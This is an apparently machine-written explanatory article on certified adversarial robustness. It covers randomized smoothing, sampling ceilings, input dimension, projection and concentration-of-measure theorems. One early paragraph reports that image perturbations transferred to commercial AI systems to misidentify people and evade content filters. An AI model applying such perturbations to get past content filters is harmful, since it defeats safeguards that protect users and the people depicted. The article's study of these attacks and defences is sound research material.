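# Input dimension and adversarial robustness: why certified radii can shrink, and what projecting the input changes

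## Perturbations, certificates and the dimension of an input

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies inputs altered on purpose to make a model err. The model is most often an image classifier, a function f that takes an image as a list of d numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and researchers usually crop its photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, so d = 150,528.

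Researchers in several lines of work argue that a large input dimension d makes classifiers easier to fool and weakens proofs of their robustness. One proposed remedy is to project the input to fewer dimensions before classifying it. The claim about proofs has three versions. The first is that the distance within which a label is guaranteed gets shorter, the second is that this distance gets shorter relative to the size of the image or of the noise used in the proof, and the third concerns the volume of the guaranteed region. One version can be true when another is false, and explaining how requires a few definitions and one formula.

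### Small changes and their size

An adversarial example is an image x + δ, where x is an image that the classifier f labels correctly and δ is a small change chosen so that f returns a wrong label. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks on published defences, defines "small" as below a fixed threshold. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) drops the threshold and describes the attacker's task as a search for the closest input to x on which the label changes. Each image then has its own distance to the nearest change of label, and a robustness proof gives a lower bound on this distance.

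The two measures of size that matter most are the l2 norm and the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the l2 norm is 0.5 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4. If colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.0 can move one value across its whole range of 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it changes each value by about two thirds of a step.

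Attacks of this kind still work on commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public image models and found that they carried over to production systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in tests that tried to make systems misidentify people or to evade content filters.

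### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An empirical defence is one that the attacks tried so far have failed to break. Most such defences train the classifier on adversarial examples, use a separate detector to reject them, or clean the input before classifying it. The evidence for these defences is that past attacks failed, but researchers broke many of them within a year or two of publication by using stronger attacks. Cullen and colleagues describe one example, in which training against single-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, researchers responded with defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that too.

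A certificate is a proof, for one input x, that the predicted label stays the same throughout a set around x. The set is commonly a ball containing every x + δ for which the l2 norm of δ is below some R, called the certified radius. The proof covers every attack that stays inside the ball, including attacks not yet invented.

Exact methods, which decide whether a label-changing δ exists, do not scale to large networks. The methods that do scale are usually conservative. They either prove that no such δ exists or give no answer, and they may give no answer even when none exists. A certified radius can therefore be much smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different label. If the radius shrinks as d grows, the cause could be a more fragile classifier or only a weaker proof.

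A constant label can also be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gives the same class a score of 0.75 whatever the input. Every image gets a certificate, even though the classifier is useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r.

### The Gaussian smoothing certificate

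Randomized smoothing produces certificates using only the network's outputs. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and a fixed noise level sigma (σ). It makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d coordinates of each copy, and runs f on every copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f returns most often.

Write p_A for the probability that f returns this commonest label on a noisy copy of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, the label of g cannot change under any δ whose l2 norm is less than

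R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability to a number of standard deviations and equals 0 at 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and 2.33 at 0.99. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. With p_A = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

The proof asks what the worst base classifier would look like. Suppose an attacker moves x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The only fact available about f is that it returns label A on a share p_A of the original cloud, and we want the f which satisfies this and yet returns A as rarely as possible on the shifted cloud. To build it, assign A first to the points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the shifted one, then to points with a less favourable ratio, and stop when the share p_A is used up. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio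 depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. Points with equal ratios therefore form flat sheets perpendicular to δ, and the worst classifier has a flat decision boundary: A on the near side, another label on the far side. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

What remains is a problem in one dimension. For a share p_A of the original cloud to fall on the near side, the boundary must sit at a distance σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving x towards it by the length of δ lowers the probability of A to

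Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and this stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. In the example the boundary is 0.58 away, and so 0.58 is the certified radius.

The formula does not contain the input dimension d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate also has standard deviation σ along every other direction, whether there are two coordinates or 150,528, and the worst case depends only on the noise along δ. For Gaussian noise and the l2 norm, this certified radius can shrink only if p_A or σ falls, and a larger d can indirectly cause either. The base classifier may classify noisy inputs less reliably when d is larger, which lowers p_A, or its designer may have to choose a smaller σ to keep it accurate.

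R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A alone, because for any longer δ the flat-boundary classifier is a counterexample. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, R equals the exact distance from x to its boundary. For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which f returns one label on a short interval around zero and another label everywhere else. After smoothing with σ = 1, g returns the same label at every point, so the true radius is infinite. At zero, however, many of the noisy copies land in the interval, which lowers p_A. If the interval runs from −0.61 to 0.61, p_A is only 0.54 and the formula certifies a radius of 0.1.

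Real networks seem to fall somewhere between. The same researchers attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and found label-changing perturbations within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images they tried and within 2R for 53%. For those 53%, the certified radius was at least half the distance to the nearest label-changing perturbation. The results for the other images are weak evidence either way, since a better attack might have succeeded.

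With more than two classes, a slightly more general radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up label. It reduces to the two-class form when p_B takes its largest possible value, 1 − p_A. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the general version can certify an input even when p_A is below one half. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the two-class form gives no certificate. However, the two-class form's error rate is easier to control because it requires estimating only one probability.

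### Estimating p_A, and the ceiling that sampling sets

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label. They then run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that label.

Suppose the count is 99,000, which gives an estimate of 0.99 for p_A. Using that estimate in the formula would be unsafe, because a lucky sample could put it slightly above the true p_A. The procedure instead uses the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher would occur with probability only α, the chosen error rate. With α = 0.001, the bound is about 0.989, and the radius falls from 0.58 to 0.57. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The resulting certificate holds with at least 99.9%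 confidence, whereas one computed from the true p_A would be certain. This is still the usual procedure. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same bound to perceptual hashes, short fingerprints for recognising copies of an image.

Sampling also limits R. At best, all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label is p_A, this happens with probability p_A^n, so the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which is always below 1. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label.

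The ceiling rises slowly with the number of samples. At the same error rate, it is 1.50σ for 100 samples, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 4.35σ for a million. Cohen and colleagues write that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their own formula gives about 218,000. Even with 100,000 samples, certification took them 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 images would need more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor at that speed.

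The original ImageNet results, from 500 test images, show the ceiling. The columns give certified accuracy at each radius r.

| Noise level σ | Ceiling (3.81σ) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

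Certified accuracy at σ = 0.50 drops from 29% to zero between r = 1.5 and r = 2.0 because the sampling budget cannot certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level, not because all the images become vulnerable in that interval. (The paper's opening summary attributes the 19% accuracy at r = 2.0 to σ = 0.50, but that radius is above the limit, and the full results list the figure under σ = 1.00.) A larger σ raises the limit but lowers accuracy even on images that nobody has attacked, from 67% at the lowest noise level to 44% at the highest. The choice of σ therefore has a large effect on any reported radius even before dimension is considered, and comparisons between datasets need to account for it.

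### One radius, two dimensions

A radius of 0.58 means different things for a CIFAR-10 image and an ImageNet image, as three conversions show.

The squared length of the noise is a sum of d terms that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√d. The length varies around this figure by only about 0.7σ, however large d is, so nearly all noisy copies of x lie in a thin shell far from x. An ordinary network has not been trained on such images, which is why Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy copies.

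If an l-infinity attack may change each coordinate by up to η, the l2 length of the change can reach η√d, when every coordinate moves by the full η. An l2 certificate of radius R therefore covers all such attacks only up to η = R/√d. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, list this division by √d among the main obstacles to using smoothing on large inputs.

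Per-pixel distortion is the mean squared change per coordinate, that is, the perturbation's squared l2 norm divided by d. The term "pixel" is loose, because d counts each pixel's three colour values separately.

| Quantity | Formula | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the dimension | √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| Length of the noise, σ = 0.25 | σ√d | 13.9 | 97.0 |
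| l-infinity guarantee from R = 0.58 | R/√d | 0.0105 (2.7 steps out of 255) | 0.0015 (0.4 steps out of 255) |
| Per-pixel distortion at R = 0.58 | R²/d | 0.00011 | 0.0000022 |
| R as a share of the noise length | R/(σ√d) | 4.2% | 0.6% |

On ImageNet, the noise is about 167 times as long as the change it guards against. It can be this long because its length is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions, so its component in the direction the attacker picked is only about σ.

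ImageNet images are seven times as wide and seven times as high as CIFAR-10 images, so d is 49 times as large and √d seven times. Every change in the table is by a factor of 7 or 49, while R stays at 0.58. A claim that certified robustness falls as 1/√d may reflect only this arithmetic. Because of the sampling ceiling, R with 100,000 samples can be at most 6.9% of the noise length on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on ImageNet, however good the base classifier is. The arithmetic doesn't show whether R itself rises or falls as d grows.

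### Input dimension, intrinsic dimension and projection

Input dimension is the number of coordinates used to store an image. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how real data vary. Replacing each pixel of every CIFAR-10 image with a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels raises the input dimension to that of an ImageNet image, but leaves the content and the intrinsic dimension unchanged. Photographs of one teapot on a turntable, under fixed light, have an intrinsic dimension of one (the angle), whatever the camera's resolution.

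The manifold hypothesis is that real datasets lie on or near a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible inputs. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) builds on this hypothesis. If the data occupy only a few directions, then real images hardly vary in most of the d directions open to an attacker, and a classifier might not need those directions.

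Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find the directions in which data vary most. Suppose the data have two coordinates and form a long, thin cloud of points centred on the origin, with its long axis along the unit vector u = (0.8, 0.6). PCA first finds the direction of greatest variance, which is u. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to u. In two dimensions the only choice is v = (0.6, −0.8), which runs across the cloud. If the standard deviation is 3 along u and 0.3 along v, then u accounts for 99% of the total variance. In d dimensions, PCA continues until it has d perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance.

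Projection keeps only the first p directions. In the plane, with p = 1, it projects each point perpendicularly onto the long axis, which has unit vector u = (0.8, 0.6), and records only the position along that axis. For the point x = (2, 1), this position is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The corresponding point in the plane is 2.2u = (1.76, 1.32). The projection discards the difference from the original, (0.24, −0.32), which lies along v, the direction perpendicular to u.

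The kept directions are the columns of a d × p matrix U, the projection is Uᵀx, and the reconstruction is UUᵀx. The discarded directions span the null space of the projection. Pfrommer and colleagues compute U from a random subset of the training images and feed the reconstructed image to the classifier. They usually retrain the classifier a little because the reconstruction is slightly corrupted.

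An attacker who moves x any distance along v leaves the recorded value at 2.2, so the move cannot affect a classifier that receives only that value. A move along u changes the recorded value by the full length of the move. Any other perturbation δ is the sum of a part along u and a part along v, and only the part along u changes the recorded value. For example, the change (1, 0) has length 1 but shifts the recorded value by 0.8. Projection never lengthens a perturbation, and it shortens only those that have a component in the null space.

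PCA has two limits that the cigar example does not show. First, it does not use labels. If the two classes were the upper and lower halves of the cigar, split along its length, v would separate them and projecting onto u would mix them up. Second, it finds only straight directions. If the cigar were bent into a horseshoe, its intrinsic dimension would still be about one, because a single number gives the position along the curve, but no single straight line would capture it and PCA would need both coordinates. A linear projection can therefore need a p well above the data's intrinsic dimension.

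## Proofs about classifiers: does high dimension bring errors close?

A certified radius cannot exceed the distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. If that distance had to be short for every classifier on high-dimensional inputs, no certification method could produce large radii, whatever noise it used. Researchers have tried to prove something like this. Some study the classifier's gradient, which measures how fast its output changes as each input coordinate changes. Others study the volume of the input space, and their theorems cover every classifier, including smoothed ones, but need strong assumptions about the data.

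### A linear classifier with many inputs

A linear classifier with two labels computes a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, and returns label A when the score is positive. If the score is scaled so that w has an l2 norm of 1, the score of an image labelled A equals its margin m, the l2 distance to the decision boundary. This is because the shortest path to the boundary runs directly opposite to w, and each unit of movement along it lowers the score by one.

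The best attack with an l-infinity limit of η moves every coordinate by η in whichever direction lowers the score. Coordinate i then contributes η|wᵢ|, and the total drop is η‖w‖₁, where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack reaches the boundary when

η = m / ‖w‖₁.

With four inputs and w = (½, ½, ½, ½), the l2 norm is 1 and the l1 norm is 2, so an image with margin 1 needs a change of ½ in each coordinate to reach the decision boundary. In general, the l1 norm of a unit-length w lies between 1 and √d. It equals 1 if only one weight is nonzero and √d if all the weights have the same magnitude. In the second case, an image with margin 1 has an l2 distance of 1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its l-infinity distance is 0.018 on CIFAR-10 (4.6 steps out of 255) and 0.0026 on ImageNet (0.66 steps).

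The l-infinity distance can therefore fall as 1/√d with no change in the l2 distance. Whether m itself falls depends on the weights and the data, not just the dimension.

### Gradients of an untrained network

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) extended this reasoning to deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They start from a first-order approximation in which a small attack raises the loss, the error measure that training minimises, by about the size of the attack times a norm of the loss gradient. The relevant norm is the l2 norm for an l2 attack and the l1 norm for an l-infinity attack, for the same reason as in the linear example.

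They prove that at initialization, when the weights are still random, the l1 norm of the gradient grows as √d and the l2 norm does not depend on d. The same scaling appears in a single neuron with d inputs. It usually starts with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to d, so that its output keeps a steady size. Each weight then has a magnitude of about 1/√d, so the l1 norm of the d weights is about √d and their l2 norm is about 1. The proof extends this calculation through the layers. Wider layers add paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along those paths are smaller, which exactly offsets the increase in paths.

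The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network is feedforward and uses ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Each unit blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- For the l1 result, every input coordinate has the same pattern of connections to the output. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly and convolutional networks almost do.

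The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Networks that shrink images by averaging neighbouring values, rather than by skipping positions, have smaller gradients than the theorem predicts.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that vulnerability grows as √d under attacks in any of the usual norms. For l2 attacks, this growth comes entirely from allowing larger perturbations as d increases. They hold the typical change per coordinate fixed, which makes the permitted l2 norm grow as √d. They chose this scaling because it keeps the ratio of image to perturbation constant, and so might match a constant threshold of human perception.

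| Attack | Relevant gradient norm | Growth of the gradient norm | Growth of the budget | Growth of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, fixed limit | l1 | √d | none | √d |
| l2, fixed change per coordinate | l2 | none | √d | √d |
| l2, fixed total length | l2 | none | none | none |

A certified l2 radius corresponds to the last row, and there the theorem gives no reason to expect a decline.

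An increase in the loss is also different from distance to the boundary. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten changes the loss and its gradient but no labels. Calculating the distance requires the score as well as the gradient. For a single random neuron without a constant term, the typical score is the root-mean-square value of the pixels, whatever d is, and the weight vector has a length of about 1. If the root-mean-square value is 0.5, the typical l2 distance to the boundary is therefore about 0.5 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The images have lengths of about 28 and 194, so the distance relative to the image's length is about seven times smaller for ImageNet.

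The proof no longer applies once training changes the weights. In tests on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the √d growth of the l1 norm persisted after ordinary training but faded under strong adversarial training. They take this as a sign that the networks cause the problem. They argue that extra pixels ought to help, because neighbouring pixels are more alike at higher resolution, which makes image data more predictable.

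### Concentration of measure on a sphere

The volume arguments start from a fact about high-dimensional shapes. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a magnitude of about 1/√d. When d is large, nearly every point therefore lies close to the equator, whichever coordinate we call "north".

If we widen the northern hemisphere to include every point within 0.1 of it, the widened region covers 55% of the sphere in three dimensions and more than 99.5% in 1,000 dimensions. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In high dimensions, any set that fills half the sphere has nearly all the rest of the sphere close by.

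The result holds for any set because of an isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions that cover half the sphere, the hemisphere gains the least area when each is widened by the same distance. A region made of scattered fragments gains at least as much, because it has a larger boundary.

Suppose a classifier gives label A to at most half of the sphere. The other labels together cover at least half, so in 1,000 dimensions at least 99.5% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of a point with one of those labels. Very few points labelled A can therefore be farther than 0.1 from a different label, however the classifier was trained.

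### The theorem for the unit cube

Images with values from 0 to 1 fill a cube, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for this case. Each class has a probability density on the cube. Let U be the highest value of the density for one class, with U = 1 if that class is spread evenly over the whole cube. The classifier may be any function that assigns the class's label to at most half of the cube. Draw a random image from the class. With probability at least

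1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets the image wrong already or changes to a wrong label somewhere within an l2 distance of ε. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out that the proof gives π.)

The proof maps a Gaussian distribution onto the cube, because the isoperimetric problem has a known answer for Gaussians. Applying Φ to each entry of a vector of independent standard normal values gives a uniformly random point in the cube. Φ has slope at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Among sets with half the Gaussian probability, a half-space grows least when widened by t, and its probability becomes Φ(t). Any set with at least half the cube's volume must therefore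 cover at least Φ(√(2π)·ε) of the cube when widened by ε. The remaining volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and a class with peak density U can put at most U times that much probability there.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the left-over share is 0.0432 / 6.28, or 0.7%, so at least 99.3% of the images are misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a wrong label. With ε = 0.5, at least 85% are misclassified or within 0.5 of a wrong label. On such data, no certification method could achieve a certified accuracy above 0.7% for this class at any radius above 1.

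The dimension d does not appear in the formula because Gaussian noise has the same spread along every direction. It dropped out of the smoothing certificate for the same reason. Two linear classifiers on evenly spread data give examples in which the average l2 distance to the boundary does not fall as pixels are added. The first uses only the first pixel, with its boundary at ½, and its average distance is 0.25. The second adds up all the pixels, with its boundary at the middle value of the sum, and its average distance is 0.23 for large d.

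As d grows, an l2 distance of 1 becomes smaller relative to the typical distance between points. The squared difference between two random points of the cube averages 1/6 per coordinate, so the points lie about √(d/6) apart, which is 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet. A change of 1 is therefore 4.4% of the typical distance for CIFAR-10 and 0.6% for ImageNet. With only one coordinate, a change of 1 would cross the entire range from black to white, and the theorem would be trivially true.

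Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of per-pixel distortion γ, so that ε² = γd. In this form d does appear, as

1 − U exp(−πdγ) / (2π√(dγ)).

At γ = 0.0001 and U = 1, the guaranteed share of vulnerable images is 89% at CIFAR-10's dimension and indistinguishable from 100% at ImageNet's. The theorem is the same as before, but fixing γ gives the attacker a larger l2 budget when there are more pixels.

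The cube theorem is almost useless for l-infinity attacks, because its bound is below zero at a typical limit of 8 steps out of 255. No theorem about all classifiers could do much better, because one of them is the classifier that reads one pixel. An attacker can change its label only when the first pixel is already within 8 steps of the boundary, which is true of about 6% of evenly spread images. The √d weakness under l-infinity attacks is specific to classifiers that spread their weight over many coordinates.

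### How much depends on the density

For real images U is far above 1, and the bound is very sensitive to it. At ε = 1 the bound falls to zero once U reaches 145. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the cube, except that no coordinate falls in the top 0.2% of its range. In 3,072 dimensions the class occupies a fraction 0.998³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about 470 and the theorem guarantees nothing. If all the classes shared this slightly smaller cube, we could rescale it and apply the theorem again, with almost the same result as for the full cube. A large U therefore leaves room for a robust classifier only if different classes occupy different parts of the cube.

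When data lie exactly on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which thickens the surface and makes U finite. But U may still be so large that the bound is vacuous.

They also prove that extra pixels need not make classifiers more vulnerable. Their example enlarges the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels, by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical ones. Suppose that every classifier on the original images is vulnerable, for a random digit of some class, to a change of length ε with probability at least p. Then every classifier on the enlarged images is vulnerable to a change of length bε with probability at least p, and the converse holds. The proof converts classifiers for one size into classifiers for the other, using the fact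 that enlarging an image multiplies the length of any perturbation by b, while averaging over the blocks divides it by at least b.

A linear classifier shows the same effect. Repeating each weight b² times, once for every copy of its pixel, and dividing by b keeps the weight vector at unit length. The margin becomes b times as long, and the l-infinity distance stays the same. The attainable l2 radius therefore grows as √d, as does the l2 norm of the image. Yet in tests by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinary training produced more fragile classifiers on the enlarged digits, which points to training as the cause in that case.

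### Other concentration theorems

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two classes. One class covers a sphere of radius 1 evenly and the other a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. Comparing the length of x with 1.15 classifies every point correctly and puts every point 0.15 from the boundary in any dimension. They proved that if an imperfect classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake on it is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d.

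With d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.10. Doubling it to 0.21 would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points and saw no errors in 20 million test points, but they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 by searching along the inner sphere. For comparison, 10,000 random points on that sphere were all at least 1.25 apart. A simpler network whose form suited the task learned a perfect boundary from the same amount of data, so the errors were avoidable.

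*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalised the argument to any space in which measure concentrates. The only assumption about the classifier is that it has some constant error rate, such as 1%. Widening the error region once makes it cover half of the space, and widening it again makes it cover nearly everything. For data spread evenly over the unit cube, the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues implies that half the cube lies within a distance of 0.93 of an error region with 1% of the volume, and 99.4% of the cube lies within 1.93. The general theorem has looser constants, but it also covers inputs with d independent coordinates, where an attacker needs to alter only on the order of √d of them. That case does not describe images, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent.

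Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use a more realistic model of images. They assume that a smooth function, such as an image-generating network, turns k independent Gaussian numbers into an image. "Smooth" means that moving the k numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L. If no class has more than half of the probability, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of a different label. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √k. With L = 1, an attacker needs to move those 83% of images by at most 20% of that length when k = 100 and at most 2% when k = 10,000.

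This result depends on k, which acts as the intrinsic dimension, and not on the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues also anticipate the use of projection by constructing a modified classifier that first replaces any input with the nearest image the generator can produce, then classifies that image. If the original classifier resists changes of length r that stay among generated images, the modified classifier resists arbitrary changes of length r/2.

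| Result | Data | Classifiers covered | Distance to a wrong or different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Density of at most U on the unit cube | Any | At most 1 for 99.3% of images if U = 1 |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Any with some errors | Average of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, on a sphere of radius 1 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated space | Any with a constant error rate | Order of √d changed coordinates out of d, if they are independent |
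| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of k Gaussian numbers | Any | At most 2L for 83% of images, against a length of about √k |

The definition of a successful attack also differs between the theorems. Mahloujifar and colleagues require the classifier to get the altered input wrong, judged by that input's own true class, so a perfect classifier is safe by definition. Shafahi and colleagues count any move away from the original class. If two classes fill the left and right halves of a cube, nearly every image is close to the other half, and a short step may produce a genuine member of the other class, which would fool a human as well. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision really does resist small changes, smooth generators with many independent inputs cannot be an accurate model of natural images.

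More recent work applies similar geometry to particular networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Like the gradient theorem, this result applies to networks before training.

### When robust classifiers can exist

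*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition on the data for a robust classifier to exist. The required property is that most of a class's probability lies in a region of tiny volume. The paper calls this "concentration", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, the phenomenon that makes robustness hard. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it localization.

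The necessary condition assumes that the data lie in a ball of radius 1, away from its edge. Suppose some classifier stays correct under every l2 change of up to ε for all but a share δ of the data. Then at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability inside a set with volume at most C exp(−εd), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the K classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest region as C.

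In the proof, let A be the region that receives the class's label. An image in A is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it also lies in A, so the safe images form a core, which is A with a layer of thickness ε removed from its edges. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on how volumes grow when one shape is added to another, implies that the core has at most (1 − ε)^d times the volume of A. For ε = 0.01 and d = 3,072, this is 4 parts in 10¹⁴. A class spread evenly over A would therefore have almost none of its images in the core, as Shafahi and colleagues describe.

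Exponentially small volumes are easy to produce in high dimensions. For example, a ball of radius 0.99 satisfies the condition inside a ball of radius 1. CIFAR-10 images have l2 norms of up to 55, so ε = 0.01 on the scale of Pal and colleagues corresponds to about 0.55 in ordinary pixel units. For a fixed radius r in pixel units, ε is about r/√d and the required volume factor is exp(−r√d). With r = 0.5, this factor is about 10⁻¹² for CIFAR-10 and below 10⁻⁸⁴ for ImageNet. The same absolute radius therefore requires far stronger localization in the larger space, though such localization is also easier to achieve there.

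Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region, so the sufficient condition adds separation. Each class k needs a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most a share γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then fails on at most a share δ + γ of the data under changes of up to ε. This classifier widens every set by ε and gives each widened set its own label, leaving out any overlap. An image in S_k that is more than 2ε from the other sets can move by ε in any direction and still be more than ε from them. The definition puts no explicit limit on volume, but the necessary condition implies that at least one class has a small volume.

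One of their examples uses images in a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1. Images in the first class have a first coordinate very close to zero, images in the second class have a second coordinate very close to zero, and all other coordinates are free. Only images in which both coordinates are small are at risk. At ε = 0.05, the best classifier fails on at most about 10% of the data for any d. Each class varies freely in d − 1 directions, so its intrinsic dimension is nearly as high as its input dimension. The robustness here comes from the gap between the classes and does not require low-dimensional data.

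These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems, which hold for flatter distributions. They prove only that a robust classifier exists. In general they give no way to find it from a limited number of examples, and other researchers have shown that the search can be computationally hard. An exception is data near several low-dimensional subspaces, for which Pal and colleagues construct a classifier with certificates.

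*It Is All About Data* (2023) surveys attempts to measure how far real datasets meet such conditions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) accept the objection to the impossibility theorems, because their measurements suggest that image classes are localized strongly enough to make the cube bound vacuous. Separation is much harder to check, and they consider a direct test on natural images generally intractable. Their attacks still needed less per-pixel distortion at higher resolution. They leave open whether this is due to the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

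## Proofs about smoothing: when the certified l2 radius shrinks with dimension

The Gaussian smoothing formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not contain the input dimension d. Several papers nevertheless prove that randomized smoothing suffers from a "curse of dimensionality", meaning that it gets worse as the number of coordinates grows. Most of these proofs concern norms other than l2 or noise other than Gaussian noise. The best-known l2 bound covers Gaussian noise, but for that noise it falls with d only if σ falls too. Whether the certified l2 radius shrinks with d therefore depends largely on whether the designer must use a smaller σ as d grows, which varies with the shape of the region that the base classifier assigns to each class.

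### Norms above l2

The l2 and l-infinity norms are both lp norms. The lp norm of a change δ is the p-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power p. Setting p = 2 gives the l2 norm, and as p grows, the lp norm approaches the l-infinity norm. For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the l2 norm is 0.5, the l4 norm is 0.43 and the l-infinity norm is 0.4.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for p above 2, the largest lp radius that smoothing can certify falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). The result holds for a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The rate is 1/d^(1/4) for the l4 norm and 1/√d for the l-infinity norm. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound does not shrink with d.

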